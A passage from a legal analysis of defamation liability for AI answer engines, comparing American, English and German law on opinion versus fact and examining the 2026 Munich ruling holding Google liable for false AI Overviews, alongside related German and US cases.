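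The agencies did worse in *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* (2009). Investors had bought notes from an investment vehicle called Cheyne, relying on high ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, lost money, and sued for fraud. The agencies argued that ratings are opinions on matters of public concern. The judge refused to dismiss the case because the agencies had supplied these ratings to a select group of investors, not to the public. She also held that an opinion can be actionable if the speaker does not believe it or has no factual basis for it.

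That ruling may not apply to answer engines. The Abu Dhabi claimants were readers who had relied on a flattering rating, while Harrow Freight would be the subject of an unflattering one and would sue for defamation, not fraud. Each answer does go only to the person who asked for it, and the Supreme Court decided in 1985, in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders*, that a credit report sent to five subscribers did not involve a matter of public concern. But a provider can reply that anyone may put the same question to its engine, as anyone could look up a PageRank. The comparison with a select group is stronger if the engine writes confidential supplier reports for paying corporate clients.

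### England: the honest opinion defence

English law presumes that a defamatory statement of fact is false, so the defendant has to prove it true. A provider that cannot do so will want its answer to count as opinion, because section 3 of the Defamation Act 2013 gives it a defence if it can show three things.

The statement must be one of opinion, judged by how an ordinary reader would understand it. The government's explanatory notes to the *Defamation Act 2013* (2013) treat an inference of fact as a form of opinion, which makes the category wider than in the United States. Statistics could disprove the claim "Harrow Freight probably loses more parcels than other couriers", yet an English judge could class it as opinion. RPC's *Take 10* (2026) summarizes *Vince v Tice*, in which a politician claimed that the businessman Dale Vince "supports" Hamas. The judge classed the claim as opinion,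 and the appeal judges left that ruling in place. Vince had told an interviewer that he did not support what Hamas did, according to 5RB's *Dale Vince opinion / meaning appeal dismissed* (2026).

The statement must also indicate its basis, in general or specific terms. "Unreliable, judging by complaints to the consumer office" meets this low bar, and a link to the Gazette's article might. "Trustworthiness: 3 out of 10", with no other text or link, probably doesn't.

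The provider must also show that an honest person could have formed the opinion from "any fact" that existed when the answer appeared. In July, the Court of Appeal showed in *Bridgen v Hancock* (2026) that this requirement is easy to meet. Andrew Bridgen, then a Member of Parliament, had tweeted a cardiologist's description of Covid vaccination as the biggest crime against humanity since the Holocaust. Matt Hancock, a former health secretary, tweeted about "anti-semitic" conspiracy theories from a sitting MP, and Bridgen sued. The court gave Hancock judgment without a trial. An opinion need not be fair, reasonable or even rational for the defence to apply.

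Bridgen had also relied on a letter from 26 Jewish doctors and scientists who said that his tweet was not antisemitic, and on an international working definition of antisemitism. The Court of Appeal ruled that both were irrelevant, because "antisemitic" is an ordinary word and people disagree about its meaning. An English judge would therefore probably not allow an expert panel to testify on whether "unreliable" fits Harrow Freight, even though researchers could use the panel's judgment. "Credit risk" might be different, since it has a technical meaning in finance.

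The phrase "any fact" also helps providers, because it seems to let them defend an answer with facts their engines never retrieved. If an engine called Harrow Freight unreliable because of an invented lawsuit, the provider's lawyers could look for the 41 complaints afterwards. They would still have to defend the claim about the lawsuit separately, as a statement of fact.

### Who holds an answer engine's opinion?

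Even if a defendant meets all three conditions, the defence fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion. This is very hard to show against a human critic, because the Court of Appeal treats it as close to an accusation of fraud and requires each piece of evidence to make dishonesty probable by itself. Showing that the opinion was unreasonable is not enough. Showing recklessness is not enough either, because a person either holds an opinion or does not.

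It could be easy to prove that a provider did not hold the opinion. Nobody at the company has thought about Harrow Freight, and the usual account of the technology, that no employee writes or approves the answers, amounts to admitting this. The strict standard of proof developed around accusations of lying, and Harrow Freight would not be accusing the provider of lying. The judgment allows that there may be exceptions to the rule that expressing an opinion you don't hold is dishonest, and machine-written text looks like a good candidate.

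The provider might answer that the model is the author. The Act has a rule for a defendant who publishes someone else's opinion, such as a newspaper editor who prints a columnist's. The editor loses the defence only if he knew, or ought to have known, that the columnist did not hold the opinion. But the Act defines this author as "another person", and a language model is not a person in English law. Even if a court read "person" to include a model, a provider that had told its users that its model has no beliefs would have trouble denying that it knew the model did not hold the opinion.

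A better reply is that the provider holds the opinions its system produces because it built the system and stands behind it. A bank that scores borrowers with a formula can similarly say that it believes the result because it believes the formula measures risk. But the bank can show how the result follows from the formula, whereas a provider usually can't derive "unreliable" from any standard it has adopted. An engine's answers can also vary between runs, as described earlier. If an engine calls Harrow Freight unreliable in one run out of ten and dependable in the other nine, the provider would have to hold both opinions.

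A court might also decide that the sincerity test makes no sense for machines and ignore it. Providers would then have more protection than people, since a human critic can lose the defence by being insincere and a provider never could. That seems a strange result for a defence of honest opinion. No English court appears to have decided the question. Browning (2026), in *Libel by Chatbot*, writes that defamation law presupposes a human speaker with a human state of mind, and expects British courts to treat AI providers as primary publishers who must rely on ordinary defences such as truth. Truth is an awkward defence for a value judgment, which no one can prove true or false. The Act's defence for publications in the public interest does cover opinions, but it also depends on the defendant's belief, because the defendant must have reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the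 public interest.

One could say that a model holds an opinion, in a weaker sense, if it gives the same verdict however the question is worded and changes it when the evidence changes. This might be a reasonable standard for an answer engine, but meeting it would not help in an English court, because the test under the Act is what the defendant believed.

This question matters less in American law. In a footnote, the US Supreme Court noted that "I think Jones lied" can be false in two ways: the speaker may not think so, or Jones may not have lied. A defamation case ordinarily turns on whether Jones lied. The speaker's belief matters to fault, which raises separate difficulties when a machine produced the statement.

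### Germany: weighing the opinion

German courts also begin by asking whether evidence could show if a statement is true. LG München I's *Abgrenzung von Meinungsäußerung und Tatsachenbehauptung* (2026) concerned a statement that someone had again offered the speaker eleventh place on a list of candidates, although it was known that the speaker no longer wanted to stand. Witnesses and documents could show whether that had happened, so the Munich Regional Court classed the statement as a factual claim. The subject of a damaging factual claim can generally have it stopped if it is untrue, and the speaker usually has to prove its truth.

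For opinions, the court weighs the speaker's freedom of expression under Article 5 of the constitution against the subject's right of personality, which companies have in a narrower form. In April, the BGH (2026), Germany's highest civil court, restated in a case about the label "right-wing extremist" that courts must consider all the circumstances. The outcome depends heavily on the grounds for the opinion. The subject must tolerate a great deal if they are true, but the subject's rights usually prevail if they are untrue. Courts normally rule against a small group of statements without any weighing, chiefly abuse that no longer has any connection to an issue.

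An opinion can also be protected when its factual basis is thin rather than untrue. The magazine Der Spiegel wrote that the founders of a betting company had gone to the limits of what was legal, and beyond. A Munich appeals court agreed that this was opinion but banned it because the magazine's research did not provide weighty enough facts. In March the BGH (2026) reversed that ruling and dismissed the founders' claim. Freedom of expression also covers opinions that are "false" or given without reasons, and a critic may give a legal assessment that would not hold up to an objective check. The constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2021), had earlier lifted a ban on calling a well-known singer an antisemite, which lower courts had imposed even though they classed the label as opinion.

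Both rulings protected people who were taking part in a public debate. It is unclear whether a provider's interest in a generated sentence weighs as much, since German courts describe an opinion as someone taking a position, and it is not obvious who does so here. German courts have protected automated evaluations before. In 2020 the BGH ruled for the review site Yelp, whose software had sorted a gym's reviews into recommended and not recommended, and calculated its star rating from the recommended ones alone. *Zur Haftung für kreditbeeinträchtigende Bonitätsauskünfte* (Becker, 2011) discusses a 2011 ruling in which the same court treated a credit agency's assessment of a company as opinion, given that the underlying facts were correct. In both cases, the company that made the evaluation had chosen the criteria and could explain them.

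### Five sentences in three countries

Courts in different countries can treat the same sentence differently, mostly because of the part that could be proved false. In the table, "she" refers to the Eastmere Gazette's reporter.

| Sentence | What someone could prove false | What nobody could prove false |
|---|---|---|
| She is biased. | Conduct that the answer implies, such as taking money from a rival courier | Where fair coverage ends |
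| Harrow Freight is a risky supplier. | That it fails customers more often than other couriers, or is close to insolvency | How much risk a sensible buyer accepts |
| Harrow Freight is known for dubious practices. | That the practices exist, and that people associate the firm with them | Whether the practices deserve the word "dubious" |
| Trust score: 3 out of 10. | The data and the method, if the answer names any | That the right number is 3 and not 5 |
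| Experts disagree about her honesty. | That experts have considered her honesty, and that they disagree | Very little |

"She is biased" is the safest of the five for a provider. An American court would almost certainly call it opinion unless the context suggested something like bribery. English judges have accepted similar language, in a case about a British Medical Association email that called someone's comments prejudicial and discriminatory. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, both sides agreed that this was an opinion with an indicated basis, and Lee & Thompson's *Case Analysis* reports that the defence succeeded. A provider would still face the question of who held the opinion. In Germany, the reporter's best hope would be to show that the engine had misquoted her articles, because untrue grounds would shift the court's weighing of interests in her favour.

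"Risky supplier" resembles the negative outlook in the Moody's case, so an American claimant would probably lose unless the answer added a checkable reason, such as insolvency proceedings that never took place. An English court could treat the prediction as an inference, and a German court could treat it as an opinion, like the credit assessment. The label does damage when other businesses act on it without knowing the reasons for it. Browning describes a lawsuit in which the activist Robby Starbuck alleged that a risk-intelligence firm's report on him relied partly on false information from Meta's chatbot, and that he then had trouble getting insurance.

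"Known for dubious practices" is riskier for the provider. It implies that the practices exist and that other people know about them, much like "Jones is a liar" implies undisclosed facts. Harrow Freight would have a fair case in the United States if it could identify which practices a reader would imagine. An English judge might well read "known for" as a statement of fact. If so, the provider could not defend it by proving that rumors existed, because repeating a rumor counts as making the accusation. In a May ruling on an AI Overview, LG München I (2026), a Munich court prohibited Google from saying that a publishing house engages in dubious business practices or is known for them.

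The trust score comes closest to *Search King*, and an American court would probably protect it. In England, the provider would have difficulty meeting the requirement to indicate a basis for the score. In Germany, the score would resemble the Yelp stars, except that Yelp had a procedure. In all three countries, the firm could instead argue that a score on a ten-point scale implies that somebody measured something, and nobody did. The implied measurement is a factual claim, and the provider's own engineers could confirm that none took place. This argument is untested, and a court may decide that readers would not take such a number literally.

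"Experts disagree about her honesty" sounds the fairest but is the easiest to disprove. If no expert has ever discussed the reporter's honesty, the sentence is false and implies that there are grounds for doubting her. Its cautious wording would not protect the provider. In the United States she would have to prove that there was no such disagreement, which is hard, although she could start by demanding the experts' names. In Germany and England the provider would have to prove that the disagreement existed.

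### Is a verdict safer without reasons?

A provider's lawyer who had read *Search King* and the Moody's case might recommend giving a score, such as "3 out of 10", without the reasons. Each reason is a factual claim that a claimant could attack as false, while the score alone contains no such claim. The law may therefore encourage providers to withhold the reasons, which readers need to judge the verdict and the subject needs to contest it.

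English law removes much of this incentive, because the defence only covers opinions that indicate their basis. But a provider could easily satisfy this requirement by adding "based on customer complaints", without saying how many or about what, which would give the subject almost nothing to check.

American lawyers can answer that withholding the facts behind a verdict also creates legal risk. A bare "Harrow Freight is a scam" suggests hidden knowledge, especially from an answer engine, which users expect to have read everything. If the provider lists true and complete grounds, the reader can see that the verdict is only an inference from them. This argument works for words with a factual core, such as "scam" or "liar", but not for "dubious" or a score, where a court may find no definite fact implied. A cautious provider could therefore train its model to use the vague word. As a result,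 the incentive to withhold grounds is strongest for the least informative verdicts.

German law offers only a limited remedy for unexplained verdicts. Under the Spiegel ruling, an opinion is protected even if it gives no reasons, but any false reasons it gives weigh heavily against it. The subject can still object to a bare verdict if readers would take it to contain a factual accusation.

The incentive would do no great harm if people discounted verdicts that come without reasons. An English judge wrote in 1862, in a passage that Brennan's dissent cites, that a critic whose comment is unreasonable defames himself and not his subject. That depends on readers who know the facts, or can learn them, and who remember who made the comment. Few users of an answer engine open its sources. Someone who reads "3 out of 10" usually has nothing to compare it with, and an absurd number hurts the provider's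 reputation only if someone finds out.

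## Is an AI answer the provider's own statement?

The difference between fact and opinion matters to a provider only if the sentence counts as the provider's own. Search engines have usually answered complaints by pointing to the pages where the words came from. That defence had protected Google in Germany since the early 2000s, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), but the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) rejected it for an AI Overview on 28 May 2026. Some outlets, including Connor (2026) in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, place the ruling in June, but the judgment is dated 28 May.

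### Two Overviews about a publisher

The claimants were a Munich publishing house with twelve brands and a subsidiary of that house, which publishes mainly books and magazines on technology and history. Google did not dispute that when someone typed the name of the house's online shop into its search engine, autocomplete suggested adding the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). The accusation in the query therefore came from Google's own software.

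On 20 January 2026 the Overview for this query opened with "Yes" and stated that the house was known for dubious business practices and that people often saw it as a scam. It then listed the features of the alleged scam: hidden subscriptions, debt collectors, paid content that never became available, unanswered calls and letters, and name changes that made the firm hard to trace. Under the heading "What you can do" it advised readers not to pay unjustified demands and to object by registered letter. A search six days later produced a different text that also opened with "Yes" and added surprise bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many customers could not remember.

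The Overviews had confused the publishers with two other businesses. Both Overviews linked to an article in which a law firm warned about another company, and the article does not mention the publishers. The first Overview merged several unrelated firms into one and cited their different names as evidence that the publisher was hiding.

On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter, also by email, asking it to promise not to repeat the text and to accept a penalty if it did. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for further information. Later searches returned other Overviews, including one with a warning not to confuse the publishing house with a "dubious" firm mentioned in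 similar contexts.

The publishers asked the court for an interim injunction, a quick order to stop a statement. To get one, claimants only have to make their facts credible, for instance with a sworn declaration. It does not include damages.

Google argued that it ran a search engine, which automatically displays what other people have written, and so was liable only after someone had alerted it to an obvious violation. It said neither the letter nor the form had done so, because it could not know whether the publishers had ties to the other two firms, and the lawyers had not explained why the remaining statements were false. To defend the content, it filed customer reviews and forum posts that complained of unfulfilled subscriptions, unjustified reminders, poor service and changing names. It also argued that there was nothing left to forbid, because machine learning had since revised the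 text.

### Whose words they were

Under German law, a person whose rights have been infringed can demand that the *Störer*, or interferer, stop, even if the interferer was not at fault. A direct interferer causes the harm by its own conduct, while an indirect one contributes to harm that somebody else causes. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) applies this distinction to search engines by asking whether the operator only makes content findable or adopts it as its own. An operator adopts content if a reasonable average user would conclude that it has visibly taken responsibility for that content. The BGH has told courts to be cautious about finding adoption.

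The Munich court classed Google as a direct interferer, partly because of the form of the Overviews. They summarized the search results in new wording, opened by affirming the user's suspicion, and arranged the material into an introduction, a list of typical tricks and recommendations. None of the linked pages had that structure. The court also reasoned that Google had to accept responsibility for what the AI produced because Google had introduced it and alone could influence its algorithms.

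The court gave more weight to a second point, that the Overviews contained claims that were not in any source. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other firms or described a habit of switching between those names. A plain list of results would be unlikely to put the law firm's article at the top, since it has nothing to do with the publishers.

If an Overview counts as Google's own statement because it has its own wording and structure, then nearly every Overview does, including an accurate one. If it counts because no source contains the claim, Google is responsible only for what its system added. The publishers would have won on either basis, so the judgment does not settle which one a later court should use.

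Even the narrower basis would cover many claims. The audit of trending queries described earlier found about 98,000 claims in roughly 7,600 Overviews, or about 13 in each, and the cited pages contradicted or did not address 9.7% of the claims. That is more than one such claim per Overview on average, though most, like the one about Coachella tickets, would not harm anyone's reputation.

### The rulings on search results and autocomplete

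Google relied on two BGH decisions that had limited its liability. In the 2018 case, people insulted by forum users wanted Google to stop listing the posts. The BGH held that a search engine need not check pages before listing them. It reasoned that the internet would be unusable without search engines and that a general duty to check could threaten their existence. A search engine operator also has no contact with the people who wrote the pages, so it cannot easily find out who is right. It therefore has to act only once a specific complaint has alerted it to a violation that is clear at first glance.

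The Munich court found that neither reason applied to Overviews. Google can compare its own summary with the pages it drew on, without contacting whoever wrote them. People don't need Overviews to find their way around the internet, because they can use the list of links. At the hearing Google argued that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence for this.

Google can probably automate the comparison, as the researchers who audited trending queries did. This check would probably have caught the Munich error, because the cited article never mentions the publishers. But it would not catch a false review that the answer repeated accurately, and the court also held Google responsible for claims that may have come from reviews.

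The BGH had gone further against Google in the 2013 decision, which concerned a businessman whose name autocomplete had paired with "Scientology" and "fraud". It held that the suggestions were Google's own content, because Google's program processed users' queries and formed the combinations. To limit this liability, the BGH required Google to act only after it learned of a possible violation. The Munich court saw the Overviews as a further step, because the Overview had formulated an answer rather than proposing a question as autocomplete does.

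The court considered whether Google's duty to check an Overview should arise only after a complaint. It left the question open because the publishers had complained by email and through the form, and Google had still not compared its text with the sources. But it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. Someone harmed by a false statement in an Overview can't sue the websites, because they never made the statement. If Google could also ignore any complaint that takes some investigation to assess, nobody would have to remove a damaging falsehood that isn't obvious. Harrow Freight would be in that position if an Overview attributed another courier's fraud conviction to it, since no one can tell from the sentence alone that it is about the wrong firm.

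### Why the links did not help

Google argued that users can see from the links that an Overview summarizes other people's content, and that they know not to trust AI text blindly. The court answered that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could find out the truth. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines and website teasers. Someone who reads only the front page may rely on a self-contained headline, and the publisher cannot avoid liability by correcting it on page five. An Overview is also complete in itself, and the two in this case contained no warning that they might be unreliable.

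The court added that an Overview would lose most of its usefulness if users had to read every linked page before relying on it. The browsing data support the court, since users rarely open an answer's sources, whatever they know about AI in general. But a provider could test part of the court's reasoning by adding a prominent warning above the text. A warning alone would probably not be enough to avoid liability, because the court also held that the chance to check the sources does not remove it.

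### What the Digital Services Act did not cover

The EU's Digital Services Act contains three exemptions from liability. Article 4 covers services that only transmit information, such as internet access providers, and Article 5 covers those that store it briefly to speed up transmission. Article 6 covers hosts, which store information at a user's request and lose the exemption if they leave illegal content up once they know of it. Article 8 bars any general duty on these services to monitor what they carry. The Act gives search engines no exemption of their own, so their position has depended on analogy and on national rulings such as the BGH's 2018 decision.

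The publishers argued that none of the three exemptions applied, because the AI had compiled the text independently. The court refused Google the host exemption in Article 6(1) because Google was not acting only as a host. That fits the wording of the article, since no user had asked Google to store a sentence about the publishers. The court also refused Google the notice-and-takedown protection that search engines have under German case law. According to the German law firm SKW Schwarz, once a court treats an output as the provider's own statement, the provider is in principle liable as if it had written the content itself.

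Article 6 mattered less for an injunction than the headlines implied. Article 6(4) lets national courts order a service to end or prevent an infringement even if the exemption applies, and the Munich court relied on it to hold that the Act did not displace German law on injunctions. Google had also received a complaint, so a host in its place would have had to act if the complaint was clear enough. Classifying the answer as Google's own statement did deprive Google of the defence that the violation was not obvious. The classification would matter more in a claim for damages, which the publishers did not bring, because Article 6 shields a host that did not know about the illegal content.

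The court found that two other EU laws did not help the publishers. The General Data Protection Regulation protects only natural persons, so a journalist might have rights under it that a company lacks. The AI Act allows complaints to a supervisory authority, in addition to any remedies under national law. However, the court used the Act's definition of a provider to support its conclusion that Google was responsible for the AI's statements.

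### An opinion that nobody held

The sentence about dubious business practices mixed fact and evaluation. "Known for" implied the factual claim that a fairly large group of people knew of such practices, while "dubious" was a value judgment. The court treated the whole sentence as opinion, because the evaluation shaped its meaning and German courts read "opinion" broadly to protect free speech. The publishers could then win only if the weighing of interests favored them.

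They won it mainly because the grounds were untrue. The accusation struck at their core business of selling publications, and it rested above all on a supposed connection with subscription traps run by other firms. A sworn declaration denied any such connection, and Google did not specifically rebut it. The reviews Google filed did not reliably mention subscription traps, and nobody had checked whether the reviews were true.

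The court then gave Google's side less weight in the balancing. A foreign company can in principle invoke the constitutional protection of opinion, but an algorithm had produced this opinion, and it did not express any person's conviction. The court saw AI-assisted search mainly as a business activity, and at most secondarily as an attempt to take part in public debate.

This partly answers the question the previous section left open, of how much weight a provider's interest in a generated sentence carries in Germany. The remark was probably not necessary to the result, since an opinion based on untrue grounds usually loses anyway. But it could decide a case in which an engine gives a verdict without reasons. The BGH's Spiegel ruling protects a critic who gives no reasons, and the Munich court declined to apply it only because Google's Overview had given reasons and they were false. If an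 engine calls Harrow Freight "dubious" without giving reasons, a human critic's freedom to be unreasonable might not extend to the provider. A provider that trained its model to withhold reasons would therefore be taking a risk in Germany.

### What the court forbade and what it allowed

The court went through the accusations one at a time, and the reasons varied more than the outcome.

| Accusation against the publishers | Class | Result | Deciding point |
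|---|---|---|---|
| They run scams or dubious practices, or are known for them | Opinion | Forbidden | Untrue grounds |
| They are connected with the two other firms | Fact | Forbidden | Sworn denial, which Google did not rebut |
| They lure customers into subscription traps | Opinion | Forbidden | Google's reviews complained about other things |
| They send bills after phone calls that never took place (parent company only) | Fact | Forbidden | The law firm's article was about someone else |
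| They demand payment twice, withhold paid content, switch names to avoid tracing, and ignore calls and letters | Fact | Forbidden | Google had to make the claims credible and had only anonymous reviews |
| They work with a named debt collector | Fact | Not forbidden | The publishers had to show that it was false and had not denied it under oath |
| They sell subscriptions in a dubious way and carry out debt collection | Reader's inference | Not forbidden | The court found the statement in neither Overview |

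The speaker bears the burden of proof only for claims that damage a reputation. The court did not consider the claim about the debt collector damaging enough to shift the burden to Google, because plenty of respectable companies use debt collectors. The publishers therefore had to prove the claim false. Their sworn declaration did not address it, so they lost on this claim.

The decision in the last row looks like a mistake. The court reasoned that readers might conclude from the Overviews that the publishers sold subscriptions dubiously, and that it could not forbid readers to form opinions. It would have intervened only against an implied factual claim that readers could not avoid inferring. But the LG München I judgment includes images of the Overviews, and the first one ends by warning that this is a known scheme that sells subscriptions in a dubious way and carries out debt collection.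 The court may have read that sentence as strictly about the scheme and not the publisher, but most readers would hardly notice the difference.

Google had to pay 80% of the court costs and each publisher 10%. Each violation of the order can bring a fine of up to €250,000, or detention for the company's managers if Google does not pay the fine.

The court issued the order even though the two texts no longer appeared. In German law, a first violation creates a presumption that the speaker will repeat it, which the speaker usually removes by signing an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition. Google had not signed one, and it said it could not rule out that the algorithms would produce the statements again. The variation between runs thus counted against Google, although a provider might cite it to show that an error has been fixed. Neither Google nor the publishers could confirm that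 the statements were gone by checking a stored text, as they could with a deleted newspaper article.

### Berlin, four days later

On 1 June the regional court LG Berlin II (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about the same product. A perfume company sued for trademark infringement and unfair competition, objecting that Google's Overviews and its conversational AI Mode answered requests for "scent twins", or cheap imitations of well-known perfumes, by listing the imitations alongside the protected brand names. The company lost on both claims.

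In EU trademark law, a company infringes only if it uses the mark itself. It must engage in active conduct, control the use, and make the mark part of its own commercial communication. The Berlin court found that Google met none of these conditions. It held that a normally informed and attentive user recognizes an Overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content, so Google did not need to distance itself from the text, even if the text did not expressly refer to its sources. The court also found that Google did not control the text, because its content depended on which third-party pages matched the query. Advertisements for imitations above the Overview made no difference, since the EU's highest court had decided in 2010 that selling brand names as advertising keywords does not make Google a user of the mark.

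The two rulings conflict much less than they seem to, because the courts decided different questions. The Berlin court had to decide whether readers would associate Google's business with perfume, and few would. The Munich court had to decide who was responsible for a falsehood. Its ruling rested largely on invented content, whereas the perfume company did not argue that the Overviews had invented anything. The company also made clear that it was not suing over a failure to act after a complaint.

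The Munich court held that only Google can influence the algorithms, which is hard to reconcile with the Berlin court's finding that Google exerts no decisive influence on the answer. The Munich court's view fits the technical facts better. Google decides how pages are ranked and filtered and what instructions the model receives, and such choices can explain why its Overviews gave blunt yes-or-no answers far more often than its Gemini model did. The Berlin finding is more plausible if it means only that Google does not pick sources to favour its advertisers. The Berlin court stressed that the perfume company had presented no evidence that Google does so.

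The courts also make different assumptions about readers. The Berlin court assumes that users see the links and understand that a machine is summarizing other people's pages, while the Munich court assumes that they read a finished answer and have no reason to look further. The click data suggest that the second kind of user is far more common, although people who don't click may still know that the text is a summary. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, presents the two rulings as an emerging debate, which only a higher court can settle.

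### Other German cases

Before the Munich ruling, another German court had held a company responsible for what its software wrote. In February 2024 the Kiel Regional Court ruled against a business-information portal whose automated system had wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The fact that no employee had made the mistake did not excuse the portal. The system processed official notices and was not an answer engine, but as in the Munich case, the software had attached information to the wrong company.

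In September 2025 LG Hamburg (2025) issued an order against the operator of Grok. The @grok account had replied to a user on X with a list of organizations that supposedly depended on state money. It included the campaign group Campact and said that a high share of the group's funds came from the federal budget. Campact denied receiving any state money, and the operator submitted no evidence when given the opportunity to respond. The court held that the operator had adopted the posts by presenting them on its own account. It also rejected the idea that users discount a statement because an AI made it, reasoning that users would give Grok's answers particular weight because Grok described them as fact-based.

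The Hamburg order is short and the court decided without a hearing, so it is weaker authority than the Munich judgment. The case was also easier because the post appeared under an account that the operator runs, stayed online for everyone to read, and made a purely factual claim. An Overview appears anew for each person who searches, and the publishers had to use saved copies to prove that it had existed.

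In the same month, the Frankfurt Regional Court considered a different legal route, a competition-law suit against Google by a group of doctors over an Overview about penis enlargement surgery. The doctors lost because the text, read in full, was "ultimately not false", as PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports. But the judges considered it entirely possible that a false Overview could unlawfully obstruct other businesses, given Google's dominant position in search and the clicks that Overviews take from websites. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, this could let companies use antitrust law against false AI texts. That route would help a business that competes for visitors, such as a clinic with its own information pages, but it would do little for a journalist called biased and would not work against a provider without market power.

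A Munich copyright ruling of November 2025 addresses another possible defence, that the user caused the output. According to its headnotes, published in Bavaria's legal database (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), the operators of a language model are liable when its outputs infringe copyright, because they control the process. Control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but simple prompts are not enough. In defamation cases, this would protect a provider against someone who coaxes an engine into an insult and then complains. The publishers' query was a name and a word that Google had suggested, so it would not count as provocation.

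No court that found a damaging statement about a company or group to be false excused the operator because software had written it. The Frankfurt and Berlin applicants lost for other reasons. First-instance rulings on such different facts don't settle the law, but their results are less divided than the disagreement between Munich and Berlin over users suggests.

### Objections to the Munich reasoning

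In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) finds the falsehood in the Munich case ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. One reason for unease is the breadth of the court's first argument, that wording and structure make the statement Google's. Suppose the Eastmere Gazette misprints 4 complaints as 41, and an Overview restates the number in its own wording and structure. Under that argument, Google would have to stop repeating the number and would bear the burden of proving it true, even though its system reported the source faithfully. If an ordinary search result carried the same misprint, Google would have to act only after a complaint about an obvious violation.

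A defender of the ruling can reply that being treated as the speaker does Google no harm when the statement is true. When it is false, Google can remove it, which is all that an injunction requires. This reply works for injunctions, which do not depend on fault, but is weaker for damages. In a damages case, a court could take account of faithful reporting by finding that a provider was not negligent if it relied on a reputable newspaper. A later court could also limit the rule to claims that appear in no source and leave accurate summaries to the BGH's older rules.

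The ruling also seems to treat the Overview as Google's for purposes of liability and as nobody's for purposes of free speech. These are separate questions, although it is odd to say that Google expressed an opinion if no one there held it. A company is responsible for damage its machines do, whatever its managers believe, while freedom of opinion protects people who want to take a position. The court classed the sentence as an opinion because of how an impartial and sensible audience would understand it, so nobody had to hold that opinion.

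The court's weighing of interests is easier to criticize. It set the publishers' reputation against Google's interests, which it gave little weight, and hardly considered the people who type "scam" because they are about to hand over money. The German constitution also protects the freedom to inform oneself from generally accessible sources, and a warning about a real fraud serves that freedom whether a journalist or an algorithm wrote it. Considering these readers would not have changed the Munich result, since nobody benefits from a warning about the wrong company. But where a warning rests on true facts, a court that repeated the Munich formula could undervalue a useful warning, so it should count the readers' interest separately from the provider's.

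### The appeal

Google announced in June that it would appeal, as Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported. Ferra.ru's *Google обжалует решение суда ФРГ по ошибкам в ИИ-ответах* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, states that the company considers the decision wrong and maintains that most Overviews are correct, but concedes that some lose context or misread online content. No appeal decision appears to have been issued by early December 2026.

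An appeal would go to the Higher Regional Court in Munich and end there, because German procedure does not allow interim injunction cases to reach the BGH, Germany's highest civil court. The BGH could decide whether an Overview is Google's own statement only if one side pursued full proceedings or another claimant brought a case.

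## What must a claimant prove in the United States?

The Munich publishers won their order about four months after the first Overview appeared, without having to show that anyone at Google was at fault. An American claimant must prove more, and usually sues for money because American courts hardly ever forbid a statement before trial. Section 230, the American form of intermediary protection, may end the case at once. If it doesn't, the claimant must prove publication, fault and, in most cases, harm. The law professor Eugene Volokh counted nine American claims of this kind by mid-June in *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, the blog he founded. Only one of the suits described below has ended in a judgment on the merits, which the provider won.

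### Who provided the information?

Section 230 protects a service only for information "provided by another information content provider", and the statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, in whole or in part, for creating or developing the information. Two parties can therefore be responsible for the same sentence, and a service that helped develop it can't use the protection.

Courts decide whether a service helped develop content by asking if it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it matched people on the answers. Fair housing groups called this illegal discrimination. A federal appeals court held that the site had helped develop those parts of the profiles. The site kept its protection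 for an open text box where users could write whatever they liked. In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), another appeals court protected a gossip site whose operator chose which readers' posts to publish and added his own remarks, because the defamatory parts came from the readers.

Providers can build on these decisions, and *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) helps them most. Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name and found a Google excerpt that put the phrase "indecency with a child", from an adjacent case in the source, next to the title of his own, unrelated lawsuit. The appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, however misleading the excerpt was, because its software had only cut and formatted someone else's text. A provider can argue that an answer engine also processes other people's pages automatically at a user's request, and that its summary is a longer excerpt.

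The counterargument is that an excerpt contains only words from the page, while a language model composes new sentences, and Section 230 does not protect anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the statute as members of Congress, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. Volokh agrees in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026).

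The two arguments fit different answers. If an engine quotes the customer who says Harrow Freight kept her money, she provided the information. If it calls the firm a scam and no web page does, nobody else provided the accusation. Sergii Grybniak's suits against Google and X fall in between. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, accused Grybniak of fraud in a sale of crypto tokens. A court found that he had sold unregistered securities but made no finding of fraud, and he settled without admitting any. He alleges that both companies' engines reported that a court had held him responsible for deception. In the sample that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, Grok's reference to the SEC seems true, but its reference to a court ruling seems wrong. Grok therefore seems to have added a court's endorsement to the SEC's accusation. Because an accusation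 alone does not establish guilt, that addition looks like a material contribution, though X could answer that the SEC's charge had already harmed Grybniak's reputation.

A provider may have two defenses when a claimant sues over an evaluation. Suppose the Eastmere Gazette misprints 4 complaints about Harrow Freight as 41, and an answer engine calls the firm unreliable on that basis. The provider could argue that Section 230 protects it from liability for the Gazette's number and that "unreliable" is an opinion. Harrow would have to show that the engine's own sentence implied something false that the Gazette had not written.

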